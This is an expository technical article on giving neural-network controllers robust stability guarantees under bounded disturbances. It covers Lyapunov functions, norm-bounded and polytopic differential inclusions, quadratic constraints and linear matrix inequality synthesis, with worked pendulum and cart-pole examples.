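# Neural-network controllers with stability guarantees under worst-case disturbances

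## What a stability guarantee says and what it assumes

A controller is a rule for choosing the next action on a physical system based on its current state. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, and the programs that keep legged robots upright. Classical controllers are mostly simple formulas, often linear ones that make the correction proportional to the error. Engineers now also train neural networks as controllers, usually by reinforcement learning, which tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network to favor those that work better. A network can represent much richer rules than a linear formula and often controls the same machine better on average. But training alone does not prove that the machine will stay under control when a disturbance differs from those used in training.

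Robust control, an older branch of engineering mathematics, provides proofs of stability for every disturbance up to a stated size. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) points out that it tends to yield simple controllers that perform poorly in ordinary conditions. Several methods now combine robust control with neural networks, so that a network chooses the actions and a proof covers the resulting controller.

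### The feedback loop and the disturbance

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers needed to predict what it does next. For a pole balanced on a cart, these are the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities. Many times a second, sensors measure the state, and the policy (the controller) turns the measurement into an action u, such as a motor force, which changes the state. The plant and policy together form the closed loop. The disturbance w covers everything else that moves the state, including wind, friction and errors in the model. Model errors count as disturbances because a pole heavier than the model assumes moves like the assumed pole with an extra force on it.

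A plant with a single state variable is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

ẋ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|.

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the target is x = 0. When u and w are both zero, the state's distance from the target doubles every 0.69 units of time, much as an unattended pole tips over. The disturbance can be at most half as large as the current distance from the target.

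With the policy u = −1.2x and no disturbance, the closed loop is ẋ = −0.2x, and the state decays to zero. With the disturbance w = 0.5x, the closed loop is ẋ = 0.3x, and the state grows without limit, doubling every 2.3 time units, even though the disturbance stays within its bound at every instant.

Training on average dynamics is unlikely to reveal this. Suppose a simulator sets w to +0.5x or −0.5x with equal probability at each step. The pushes cancel on average, so the state shrinks at roughly the undisturbed rate, and only about one in a million twenty-step runs has every push in the harmful direction. A real machine with a wrongly modelled payload can produce the harmful push at every step.

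Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, measured how much worse controllers can perform under a disturbance that was absent from training. They used DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train controllers from twenty random seeds to balance a simulated pole on a cart. The mean cost was 0.61 with no disturbance and 28.76, about 47 times as high, under a constant sideways force that was not part of training. Lee and Lee also tried domain randomisation, a common remedy, by redrawing the masses of the pole and cart at the start of every training episode. This helped with unfamiliar masses, lowering the cost at the worst combination tested from 19.40 to 11.78, but it raised the cost under the sideways force to 53.59. Lee and Lee note that this was not a worst-case test, because the force was fixed in advance and not chosen to hurt the controller.

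Kim and Sreenath (2026) observe in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that however many models are sampled in simulation, the worst case may lie between them. They also warn that a policy prepared for every conceivable model becomes too cautious to be useful. A stability proof needs a bound on the disturbance, and the usefulness of the guarantee depends heavily on which bound is chosen.

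### Lyapunov functions and exponential convergence

Nobody can test a controller against infinitely many disturbance signals. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed a method that avoids this and doesn't require solving for the motion. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If V decreases along every possible motion, the state must approach the target. The usual example of such a function is the energy of a pendulum with friction.

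A common form of the requirement is V̇ ≤ −αV for some α > 0, where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The proof that this forces convergence is short. The product e^(αt)V has the derivative e^(αt)(V̇ + αV), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value. Therefore

V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0)).

If V also lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖² for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then

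‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(c₂/c₁) · e^(−αt/2) · ‖x(0)‖.

This property is exponential stability. The state's distance from the target shrinks at the rate α/2, half the rate of V, because V behaves like a squared distance. The factor √(c₂/c₁) allows the state to move away from the target at first. Weaker notions of stability don't specify a rate. Asymptotic stability requires only that states starting near the target stay near it and converge to it, and Lyapunov stability requires only that they stay near it.

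For the one-variable plant, take V = x² and a linear policy u = −kx. Then

V̇ = 2xẋ = 2(1 − k)x² + 2xw ≤ (3 − 2k)x²,

because 2xw can be at most x², its value when w = 0.5x. Asking for α = 1 means 3 − 2k ≤ −1, so every gain k of 2 or more is safe, and the distance to the target at least halves every 1.4 time units whatever the disturbance does within its bound. Gains between 1.5 and 2 also converge, more slowly. At exactly 1.5 the disturbance can hold the state where it is, and below that it can drive the state away.

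This calculation holds for every x, which is unusual. Suppose the motor cannot push harder than |u| = 1, so that the policy u = −2x levels off once |x| reaches 0.5. Without a disturbance, the state still returns from any start with |x| < 1. Against the worst disturbance, it returns only from |x| < 2/3, because beyond that point 1.5|x| exceeds the motor's limit. The set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target is called its region of attraction. The inequality V̇ ≤ −V holds only on the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5, and certified regions are often smaller than true ones in this way. The standard way to certify a region is to find a level c such that V decreases everywhere on the set where V ≤ c, except at the target itself. A state that starts in that set then stays in it.

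Stability is difficult to guarantee with a neural network in the loop because training uses finitely many samples, whereas stability has to hold over the whole continuous domain (*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, 2026). A Lyapunov function that decreases at a million sampled states may still increase between two of them.

A correct theorem can cover less than a reader expects. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built the decrease condition into the reward of a reinforcement-learning problem and proved exponential stability by essentially the two steps above. Their theorem holds near the target for the policy that solves the learning problem exactly. It does not by itself cover a trained network that only approximates that policy.

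### When the disturbance never dies away

The bound |w| ≤ 0.5|x| has a convenient feature: the disturbance vanishes at the target. A steady crosswind does not. Suppose instead that |w| ≤ δ for some fixed δ, and keep the policy u = −2x, so that ẋ = −x + w. A constant w = δ then holds the state at x = δ for ever. Convergence to zero is simply false, and no proof technique will rescue it. What remains true follows from one inequality. Since 2xw ≤ x² + w²,

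V̇ = −2x² + 2xw ≤ −x² + w².

So V falls whenever |x| is larger than δ, and the state must come down to the neighbourhood of the interval |x| ≤ δ and stay there. This property is called ultimate boundedness. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which there are radii b and c such that, for any a < c, a state starting within a of the target comes within b of it after a time that depends only on a and b, and stays there. The paper's Lyapunov function has to decrease only outside a small ball of radius μ, and setting μ = 0 gives asymptotic stability again. The definition allows the state to jitter or circle indefinitely within the radius b. It also puts no limit on b, so a drone that hovers somewhere within ten metres of its landing pad is ultimately bounded.

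Ultimate boundedness fixes the size of the disturbance in advance. Input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, links the final error to whatever size the disturbance turns out to have:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|w|).

The term β bounds the effect of the starting state and decays over time. The term γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the largest disturbance. In the example, the estimate is |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + sup|w|, so a weaker wind gives a smaller bound on the final error. The inequality V̇ ≤ −x² + w² proves this estimate. Mironchenko and Prieur (2019) explain in *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* that functions like V decrease as long as the state is large compared with the input.

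Ordinary stability implies this property for linear systems but not for nonlinear ones. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives the counterexample ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)w. With w = 0, every state decays exponentially. With w = 1, the state reaches infinity in finite time, after about 2.4 time units if it starts at the target. The state can grow without bound even when the disturbance fades to zero. For example, when w = 1/√(2t + 2), one solution is x = √(2t + 2). This closed loop arises from a natural design in which the policy cancels the plant's nonlinearity. Adding −x to the policy fixes the problem, because the closed loop then contains −x³, which outgrows the disturbance term. A stability proof that assumes w = 0 would hold for both designs.

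Because input-to-state stability is so general, it is only qualitative. Sontag's survey *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* states that the theory concerns whether gains exist, not how large they are. One of its theorems shows that input-to-state stability is equivalent to having a margin, a function ρ such that the loop still converges under every disturbance with |w| ≤ ρ(|x|). The bound 0.5|x| has this form. The size of the margin matters in practice. The failed policy u = −1.2x is input-to-state stable, but its margin ends at 0.2|x|, so a disturbance of 0.5|x| destabilizes the loop.

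The L2 gain does put a number on the response. Call the integral of a squared signal its energy, and pick an output z whose size matters, such as the tracking error. The L2 gain is the smallest γ for which, starting from rest at the target, the output energy never exceeds γ² times the disturbance energy. Integrating V̇ ≤ −x² + w² over time gives

∫x² dt ≤ x(0)² + ∫w² dt,

so with z = x and u = −2x the gain is at most 1. For a general k above 1 it is 1/(k − 1), which comes to 5 for u = −1.2x. H-infinity control is the art of designing controllers that keep this number below a chosen limit. Since energy is a total over time, the gain does not limit how far the output swings at any one moment, and it is silent about parts of the state that do not show up in z. It is also a maximum over all disturbances of finite energy, which makes it hard to estimate by trial. Lee and Lee train against an adversary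 with a similar ratio as the objective, and they say plainly that the result is no H-infinity guarantee, because their ratio is evaluated against a single learned adversary.

### Measuring performance and finding certificates

None of these properties measures how well the controller does its job. For that, most of the field uses the quadratic cost of the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, from time zero to infinity.

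The matrix Q weights distance from the target, and R weights control effort. For a linear plant without disturbances, the optimal policy is linear and is given by a classical formula. In the one-variable example with Q = R = 1 and w = 0, a gain k gives an objective value of (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)) times x(0)². The multiplier is 6.1 for k = 1.2 and 2.5 for k = 2, and it is smallest at k = 1 + √2, about 2.41. The optimal linear policy happens to be safe in this example. If the disturbance could reach 1.5|x|, safety would require a gain above 2.5, and the optimal policy would fail to stabilize the plant in the worst case.

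With more than a few state variables, semidefinite programming replaces algebra by hand. Like a linear program, a semidefinite program minimises a linear function, but its unknowns are matrices and its constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Lyapunov conditions can be written in this form. The function V = xᵀPx is positive away from the target exactly when all eigenvalues of P are positive, and requiring V to fall along every motion gives a similar condition on a matrix built from P, the plant and the policy. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at an answer that is best only among its neighbours. For suitable plants, Donti and colleagues solve one such program to get both a linear controller and the matrix P that proves it stable. Minimising a bound on quadratic cost at the same time gives the robust LQR controller.

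### The four conditions in every guarantee

The guarantee that the policy u = −2x is stable depends on four assumptions. The real plant must belong to the set of models that the proof covers, here ẋ = x + u + w. The state must start in the certified region, which here is the whole line. The disturbance w must stay within its bound. The controller must compute the action from the true current state and apply it continuously, with no limit on its size.

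The guarantee can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped. If the disturbance can reach 1.2|x|, the policy can fail from any start except the target itself. If the motor is limited, the region where the guarantee holds shrinks from the whole line to |x| < 2/3. If a computer measures the state once every h time units and holds the action constant in between, each interval multiplies an undisturbed state by 2 − e^h, and the loop diverges once h exceeds about 1.1. In the monograph *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) therefore asks for timing tests and fault handling alongside the theorem. It also distinguishes stability from safety, since a robot can converge to its goal along a path that runs through an obstacle.

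*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts robust learning methods by what is perturbed: the observation, the dynamics, the action or the reward. A disturbance w acts on the plant, and the policy receives accurate measurements of its effect. A sensor perturbation doesn't act on the plant directly but gives the policy a false reading. If the sensor reads x + v, the policy u = −kx applies −kx − kv. The extra term −kv acts as a disturbance that does not vanish at the target, so it violates the bound |w| ≤ 0.5|x| there. A constant disturbance w moves the resting point by w/(k − 1), which can be made arbitrarily small by raising the gain k. But a constant reading error v moves it by k/(k − 1) times v, which is more than the error itself however large k is.

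## Describing the plant by a set of models

The one-variable example assumed the bound |w| ≤ 0.5|x|. For a real machine, an engineer has to derive such a bound, usually from nonlinear equations of motion. Engineers usually replace these equations with a set of linear models that together allow every motion the machine can make. If every motion in the set converges to the target, the machine's own motion converges too. The set also allows motions that the machine never makes, and the controller has to stabilise those as well, so the set should be as small as possible.

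### Linear differential inclusions

When |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, the plant ẋ = x + u + w moves at each instant like ẋ = ax + u for some number a between 0.5 and 1.5. The number may change from one instant to the next, for any reason. A linear differential inclusion (LDI) extends this idea to many state variables:

ẋ ∈ Ωx,

where Ω is a set of matrices. Any motion is allowed if, at every instant, its rate of change equals some matrix in Ω times the current state. With a control action and a disturbance, Donti and colleagues write the inclusion as ẋ ∈ A(t)x + B(t)u + G(t)w.

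Despite the word "linear", this form covers nonlinear plants, because w may depend on x and u in any way. A proof that holds for every signal w within the bound also holds for the particular w that equals the plant's nonlinear part. The dynamics may contain sharp jumps, which methods that assume smooth dynamics do not allow.

Two kinds of LDI do most of the work in practice. The norm-bounded LDI (NLDI) has one fixed linear model and a limit on the length of w:

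ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

A and B form the linear model, and G sets the directions in which the disturbance acts. C and D determine how the limit grows with the state and the action. The one-variable plant has A = B = G = 1, C = 0.5 and D = 0.

The polytopic LDI (PLDI) has no w. Its matrices vary instead:

ẋ = A(t)x + B(t)u, with (A(t), B(t)) in the convex hull of (A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L).

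The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the listed models, which are called its vertices. The one-variable plant has the vertices (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1). For a given state and action, V̇ depends linearly on A and B, so its largest value occurs at a vertex, and a proof needs to check only the vertices. With u = −2x and V = x², the vertices give V̇ = −3x² and V̇ = −x², and every weighted average of the two models gives a value in between. An engineer can also build a PLDI directly from measurements by estimating a linear model for each of several machines from the same production line and using those models as the vertices.

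### Bounding one nonlinear term by hand

A pendulum balanced upright, in units that set its physical constants to one, follows θ̈ = sin θ + u, where θ is the angle from vertical. Setting w = sin θ − θ turns this into

θ̈ = θ + u + w,

which is still exact. The ratio sin θ/θ falls steadily from 1 at θ = 0 to 0 at θ = π. For all angles up to r, therefore,

|w| ≤ ε|θ|, with ε = 1 − (sin r)/r.

This is an NLDI with D = 0. To see what the choice of r costs, take the policy u = −2θ − 2θ̇ and the Lyapunov function V = θ² + y², where y = θ + θ̇. Then θ̇ = y − θ and ẏ = −y + w, so

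V̇ = −2θ² + 2θy − 2y² + 2yw ≤ −(1 − ε)V,

because 2|θy| is at most θ² + y².

| Largest angle r (radians) | Bound ε | Guaranteed decay rate of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 |

A wider range covers more of the plant's motion but loosens the bound and slows the guaranteed convergence. The real pendulum behaves the same under this policy in every row, and only the description of it changes.

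### Fitting the bound for a cart-pole

With several variables, the fit needs a computer. Donti and colleagues carry it out for the pole on a cart, where φ is the pole's angle and φ̇ its angular velocity. The action u is a horizontal force on the cart. For a cart of mass m_c and a pole of mass m_p and length ℓ, the pole's angular acceleration is

φ̈ = [(m_c + m_p)g sin φ − u cos φ − m_p ℓ φ̇² sin φ cos φ] / [ℓ(m_c + m_p sin² φ)].

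Near the upright position, with no force, this is approximately

φ̈ ≈ [(m_c + m_p)gφ − u] / (ℓm_c).

The cart's acceleration has a similar approximation. (The paper's printed matrix omits the ℓ under u, although the derivative from which it follows includes it.)

The disturbance w is whatever the linear model leaves out, and G is the identity matrix. Two of the four entries of w are zero because the cart's position and the pole's angle change at exactly the rates given by their velocities. The other two depend on φ, φ̇ and u. They depend on u because the effect of a push changes as the pole tilts, so D cannot be zero. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, D = 0 because thrust enters the equations linearly.

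For each entry wᵢ, the method looks for a symmetric matrix Fᵢ such that

wᵢ² ≤ zᵀFᵢz, where z = (x, u),

throughout a chosen box of states and forces. The right side is linear in the entries of Fᵢ, although it is quadratic in z. At any one grid point, z and wᵢ are known numbers, so the inequality becomes a linear constraint on Fᵢ. A linear program then makes the gap between the two sides as small as possible while keeping the right side the larger at every point. With 50 grid points for each of three variables, each program has 125,000 such constraints. The box reaches 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second for the cart, 0.2 radians and 1.5 radians per second for the pole, and 10 newtons for the force.

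If the inequality holds throughout the box, Fᵢ has no negative eigenvalues and therefore has a matrix square root. Stacking the square roots gives one matrix, in which the columns that multiply the state make up C and the column that multiplies the force is D. Adding up the inequalities then gives ‖w‖² ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖², as the NLDI requires.

Fitting the bounds on a grid can miss the worst point if it lies between grid points. For the pendulum, a grid fit would be exact, because the largest ratio of |w| to |θ| occurs at the end of the range, where the grid has a point. With three variables, the fit can miss the worst point, and Donti and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "potentially slightly inexact". Enlarging C and D by a few per cent makes a violation less likely, but only a limit on how fast the error can change between grid points would rule one out. Their microgrid example involves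 no fit because they drew C at random, so that bound tests the method without describing any particular power grid.

### Bounds from derivatives

The mean value theorem gives a rigorous alternative. If a function f of one variable satisfies f(0) = 0, then f(x) equals x times the slope of f at some point between 0 and x, so bounds on the slope also bound f. With many variables, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, replaces the slope, and f(x) lies in the set of vectors obtained by multiplying x by each matrix in the convex hull of the possible Jacobians. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) proves this by applying the one-variable theorem to the component of f in an arbitrary direction. This shows that f(x) lies in every half-space that contains the set, and a closed convex set is the intersection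 of the half-spaces that contain it.

The remaining step is to bound each entry of the Jacobian over a box. Interval analysis does this by computing with ranges instead of numbers, one elementary operation at a time, so the bounds hold at every point in the box. The immrax toolbox automates this, and *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) applies it to plants with neural-network controllers.

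The theorem's bound is rigorous but looser than the direct one. The slope of sin θ is cos θ, so for the pendulum the theorem gives ε = 1 − cos r. At r = 1 this is 0.46, nearly three times the direct bound. At r = 2 it is 1.42, and the stability proof above fails because it requires ε below 1.

The other difficulty is the size of the set. If every entry of the Jacobian varies independently between a lower and an upper limit, each combination of limits is a vertex of a PLDI. Each varying entry doubles the number of vertices, and each vertex adds a matrix inequality to the later stability computation. For s states and a inputs, Donti and colleagues put the number of vertices as high as 2^((s+a)²), which is about 34 million for the cart-pole and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the quadrotor, which has six states and two inputs. The actual numbers are far smaller because most entries are constant. Six entries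 vary for the cart-pole, giving 64 vertices, and twelve vary for the quadrotor, giving 4,096.

Harapanahalli and Coogan reduce the set further when one end of the comparison is a known point, such as the target. Their path from the target to x changes one coordinate at a time, whereas the standard proof uses a straight line. Coordinates that have not yet changed stay at their target values, so fewer variables vary at each step. For f = x₁x₂, with the target at the origin and both variables between −1 and 1, the ordinary Jacobian has two entries that each range over [−1, 1]. On the new path, x₂ is still zero while x₁ changes, so the first entry is zero and only the second varies. The resulting interval matrix is never larger than the ordinary one. For the quadrotor, this leaves eight varying entries and 256 vertices.

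A designer can also wrap the whole polytope in an NLDI. The wrapped set contains the matrices A + BΔC for every Δ of norm at most 1, where B here is the matrix through which the uncertainty acts, not the input matrix. With V = CᵀC and W = BBᵀ (this V is a matrix, not the Lyapunov function), the following semidefinite program finds a small set that contains every vertex A_κ:

minimise tr(V + W) subject to W ≻ 0 and [V, (A_κ − A)ᵀ; A_κ − A, W] ⪰ 0 for every κ.

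The semicolon separates the block matrix's two rows, and ⪰ 0 means the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For the one-variable plant, with vertices 0.5 and 1.5, the solution is A = 1 and V = W = 0.5, which recovers |w| ≤ 0.5|x| exactly. With more variables, the wrapping is usually loose. Suppose the uncertainty consists of two separate numbers, each between −1 and 1, on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix. The smallest NLDI by this measure contains every 2 × 2 matrix of norm at most 1, including rotations, which couple two variables that are separate in the real plant. Because of this looseness, Donti and colleagues chose the grid fit, which gives tighter bounds but carries a small risk of error.

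### Keeping the state where the bounds hold

A bound fitted on a box is guaranteed to hold only inside it, so the stability proof must also show that the state stays in the box. A trajectory can start inside the box and still leave it. For example, if the pendulum's bound is fitted for angles up to 1 radian, a pendulum that starts at θ = 0.9 with θ̇ = 1 swings out to about 1.1 radians before it returns.

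The remedy is to nest three sets, with a level set of V (the kind of set V ≤ c that certifies a region of attraction) between the starting states and the region where the bounds hold:

starting set ⊆ {x : V(x) ≤ c} ⊆ fitted region.

The state cannot leave the level set, because it would have to cross the boundary, where the bounds still hold and V is still decreasing. The argument is therefore not circular, even though V decreases only while the bounds hold, and the bounds hold only while V keeps the state inside.

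For the pendulum, V = θ² + (θ + θ̇)² is at least θ², so the level set V ≤ 1 fits inside the range |θ| ≤ 1. If the starting angle and velocity are each at most a in magnitude, V can be as large as 5a². The guarantee therefore requires a ≤ 0.447, which makes the certified starting box less than half as wide as the range of the fit. In general, for V = xᵀPx, the largest c for which the level set V ≤ c fits inside a box |xᵢ| ≤ x̄ᵢ is the smallest of the values x̄ᵢ²/(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

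Finding suitable sets can take several attempts, because the region determines C and D, which determine P, and P determines the shape of the level sets. If the level set around the desired starting states extends outside the region, the designer can enlarge the region, which loosens the bounds, or accept a smaller set of starting states. When the fit covers a limited range of actions, as it does for the cart-pole, the policy's actions must also stay within that range throughout the level set.

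Donti and colleagues give the nesting condition for states but use a shortcut to choose the region. They ran an ordinary, non-robust LQR controller from 50 starting states, drew a box around every state it reached, and fitted C and D on that box. They say this only approximately ensures that the bounds hold along the robust policy's whole path. A trained network, or a robust controller under a hostile disturbance, can take the plant to states that the LQR runs never reached. One could check whether the box is large enough by computing the level from P.

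### Quadratic constraints

A norm bound ignores the sign of the error. For the pendulum, w = sin θ − θ always has the opposite sign to θ, but the bound |w| ≤ ε|θ| allows either sign, and the proof loses strength as r grows. Using the sign repairs it. For angles up to π, sin θ lies between 0 and θ, so 2y sin θ ≤ θ² + y² and

V̇ = −2θ² − 2y² + 2y sin θ ≤ −V.

The guaranteed rate is now 1 over the whole range, compared with 0.05 in the table's last row.

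Quadratic constraints express such facts in a common form. The plant becomes a linear system connected to an uncertain block, which receives a signal v and returns a signal q. The constraint is

[v; q]ᵀ M [v; q] ≥ 0

at every instant, for a known symmetric matrix M. The NLDI is the case v = Cx + Du, q = w, with M chosen so that the expression equals ‖v‖² − ‖q‖². Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, describe a pendulum's sine term by M = [0, 1; 1, −2], which amounts to q(v − q) ≥ 0. That condition places q between 0 and v and is called a sector bound. For a single term like this one, an NLDI centred on the slope ½ describes the same set, so the weakness of the earlier proof came from centring the model on the tangent at θ = 0.

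Such constraints can cover many plants whose exact equations are unknown. *Data-Driven Min-Max MPC with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a heated building in which an unknown function Δ(x) of the temperature error affects the next temperature. The designer knows only that Δ(x) lies between αx and βx. According to *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026), one quadratic constraint covers Lipschitz functions (whose rate of change is limited), norm-bounded and sector-bounded terms, and some recurrent neural networks. If limits on the partial derivatives are known, the constraint's matrices follow directly from them.

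Some uncertainty depends on past inputs. For example, a vibrating part keeps moving after the force on it stops, so no inequality between the present v and the present q can describe it. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) instead requires the integral of the expression from time 0 to T to be nonnegative for every T. The output can temporarily exceed its instantaneous limit if the integral is already large enough to stay nonnegative. A dynamic IQC first passes v and q through a filter, so the limits can differ by frequency.

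Junnarkar and colleagues use such a block to simplify the model of a cart that carries a flexible metal rod. The full model has four states, while their design model has two because it treats the rod as rigid. An uncertain block with a gain of at most 0.1 represents the bending. They chose 0.1 so that the flexible model's frequency response lies within the limits of the uncertain rigid model. A guarantee that holds for every model in this simpler set then also holds for the flexible cart. Choosing the bound this way requires a trustworthy model of the bending. A later method uses the same inequalities to describe a neural network's activation functions.

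### Estimating bounds from data

When the equations are unknown, the bound has to come from measurements. Suppose that ẋ = ax + u, where a is unknown, and the measurement of ẋ can be wrong by up to 0.1. If the reading is 1.05 at x = 1 and u = 0, then a lies between 0.95 and 1.15. At x = 0.1, the same measurement error would determine a only to within ±1. Set-membership estimation keeps every model consistent with all the readings, so each new reading can only remove models from the set.

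*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this idea to plants of the form ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. The method bounds the noise in all the samples together and requires V to decrease for every A consistent with the data. With this joint bound, more data can make the problem harder, because the allowance for noise covers the case where the noise in every sample is as large as possible, and so grows with the square root of the number of samples. The paper reports this effect, though it certified stability with up to 1,000 samples. An alternative is to approximate the plant by a Taylor polynomial, which needs no list of functions, and treat the remainder as bounded uncertainty. The remainder grows far from the target,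 so the guarantee is local.

A fitted model also needs an error bound between its data points. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) computes this bound as the largest error at any data point plus the spacing of the data times a limit on how fast the error can change. That limit depends on the true plant's Lipschitz constants, which the engineer must know from elsewhere because no finite data set can determine them. The bound is a constant that does not vanish at the target, so by itself it supports only ultimate boundedness. In its example, the paper takes the region from simulated trajectories, as Donti and colleagues do, but enlarges it by 10 per cent.

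All these bounds assume the noise has a known limit. Without one, data can make a model unlikely but can never exclude it. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) extends set-membership estimation to this case, including nonlinear plants that are linear in their unknown parameters. It describes the set of models by a quadratic matrix inequality, which existing robust design methods can use directly. In a linear test, a competing set based on least-squares error bounds shrank faster than this one as data accumulated.

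*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the form of the uncertainty, which may depend nonlinearly on both state and action. It trains a predictor of the uncertainty and bounds the predictor's error by conformal inference. In its basic form, conformal inference measures the errors on held-out data and uses a high quantile of them as the bound for new data. The guarantee is probabilistic, covers a finite time, and requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the samples carries no information. A controller that learns while it runs violates this condition, because each change to the policy changes which states the plant visits next. The paper leaves such data to future work.

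## Computing a robust linear controller and its certificate

Given matrices A, B, G, C and D that describe the plant and its disturbance, a solver can search for a linear policy u = Kx and a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx proves the policy is stable. Several neural methods build on K and P. For example, Donti and colleagues train a network to adjust the action Kx and use P to decide which actions are safe.

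### Why optimal control was not enough

An ordinary LQR controller that measures the full state keeps the loop stable when the actuator pushes with anything from half its modelled strength upwards. Sensors rarely measure every state variable, so engineers combined LQR with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. The combination, called LQG, is optimal when the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, and it was reasonable to hope that it kept some of LQR's tolerance for model error.

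Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that it need not. The paper's whole abstract is "There are none." Its counterexample has two states and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w, y = x₁ + noise.

Here m is the actuator's true strength, which the controller assumes to be 1. The designer chooses a weight q on the state error and an intensity σ for the noise w, which determine f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

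1 − (f + d − 4)/(2fd) < m < 1 + 1/(fd).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, and the loop is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator 2 per cent stronger than its model therefore makes the loop unstable, even though the controller is optimal. Raising q and σ narrows the stable range in this example, although designers often raised them to make a loop less sensitive to errors. Even with the smallest weights, m must stay below about 1.06.

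An optimal controller for one model may thus fail on a model very close to it. Robust design therefore includes the whole set of models in the optimisation. The methods below still assume that the policy has measurements of the full state.

### From the norm bound to a matrix inequality

For the NLDI, the goal is V̇ ≤ −αV for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖. With u = Kx, both conditions are quadratic in x and w together. The first one says that

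[x; w]ᵀ M₁ [x; w] ≤ 0, with M₁ = [(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) + αP, PG; GᵀP, 0],

because the left side equals V̇ + αV. The bound on the disturbance says that

[x; w]ᵀ M₂ [x; w] ≥ 0, with M₂ = [(C + DK)ᵀ(C + DK), 0; 0, −I].

The first inequality has to hold only where the second one does. The S-procedure turns this conditional requirement into an unconditional one. It looks for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

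M₁ + λM₂ ⪯ 0.

If such a λ exists, the first expression is at most −λ times the second, so it cannot be positive where the second is nonnegative. λ works like a Lagrange multiplier for the limit on the disturbance. With a single quadratic constraint, a suitable λ exists whenever the implication is true and some x and w satisfy the constraint strictly. With several constraints, such as separate limits on the components of w, each constraint gets its own multiplier, and suitable multipliers may not exist even when the implication is true.

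The next tool removes w. For any λ > 0, a block matrix [H, N; Nᵀ, −λI] has no positive eigenvalues exactly when H + NNᵀ/λ has none. The second matrix is the Schur complement. The reason for the equivalence is that, for a fixed x, the quadratic expression is a downward parabola in w, and the Schur complement is its value at the peak. Here the peak is at w = GᵀPx/λ, and the condition becomes

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) + αP + λ(C + DK)ᵀ(C + DK) + (1/λ)PGGᵀP ⪯ 0.

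A solver cannot handle this directly, because the unknowns K and P multiply each other and the problem is not convex. A change of variables fixes that. Set S = P⁻¹, Y = KS and μ = 1/λ, and multiply the inequality by S on both sides. The multiplication changes nothing essential, since a condition on all vectors x is the same as a condition on all vectors Sz. The result is

AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS + μGGᵀ + (1/μ)(CS + DY)ᵀ(CS + DY) ⪯ 0.

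Only the last term is still nonlinear. Using the Schur complement in the opposite direction moves it into a larger matrix:

[AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS + μGGᵀ, SCᵀ + YᵀDᵀ; CS + DY, −μI] ⪯ 0, with S ≻ 0 and μ > 0.

This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in S, Y and μ. The solver either finds a solution, which gives K = YS⁻¹ and P = S⁻¹, or reports that none exists. Boyd and Balakrishnan write in *Control System Analysis and Synthesis via Linear Matrix Inequalities* that many such problems take about as long to solve as the same number of classical Lyapunov or Riccati equations.

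For the one-variable plant with α = 1 and Y = −kS, the LMI is

[3S − 2kS + μ, 0.5S; 0.5S, −μ] ⪯ 0,

and its Schur complement is 3S − 2kS + μ + 0.25S²/μ ≤ 0. Taking μ = 0.5S gives 4S − 2kS ≤ 0, so k must be at least 2, exactly as in the hand calculation. A poorer choice of μ still gives a valid proof but demands more of the controller. With μ = S, for instance, the smallest gain is 2.125. The solver chooses μ along with the other unknowns, so it finds the better value.

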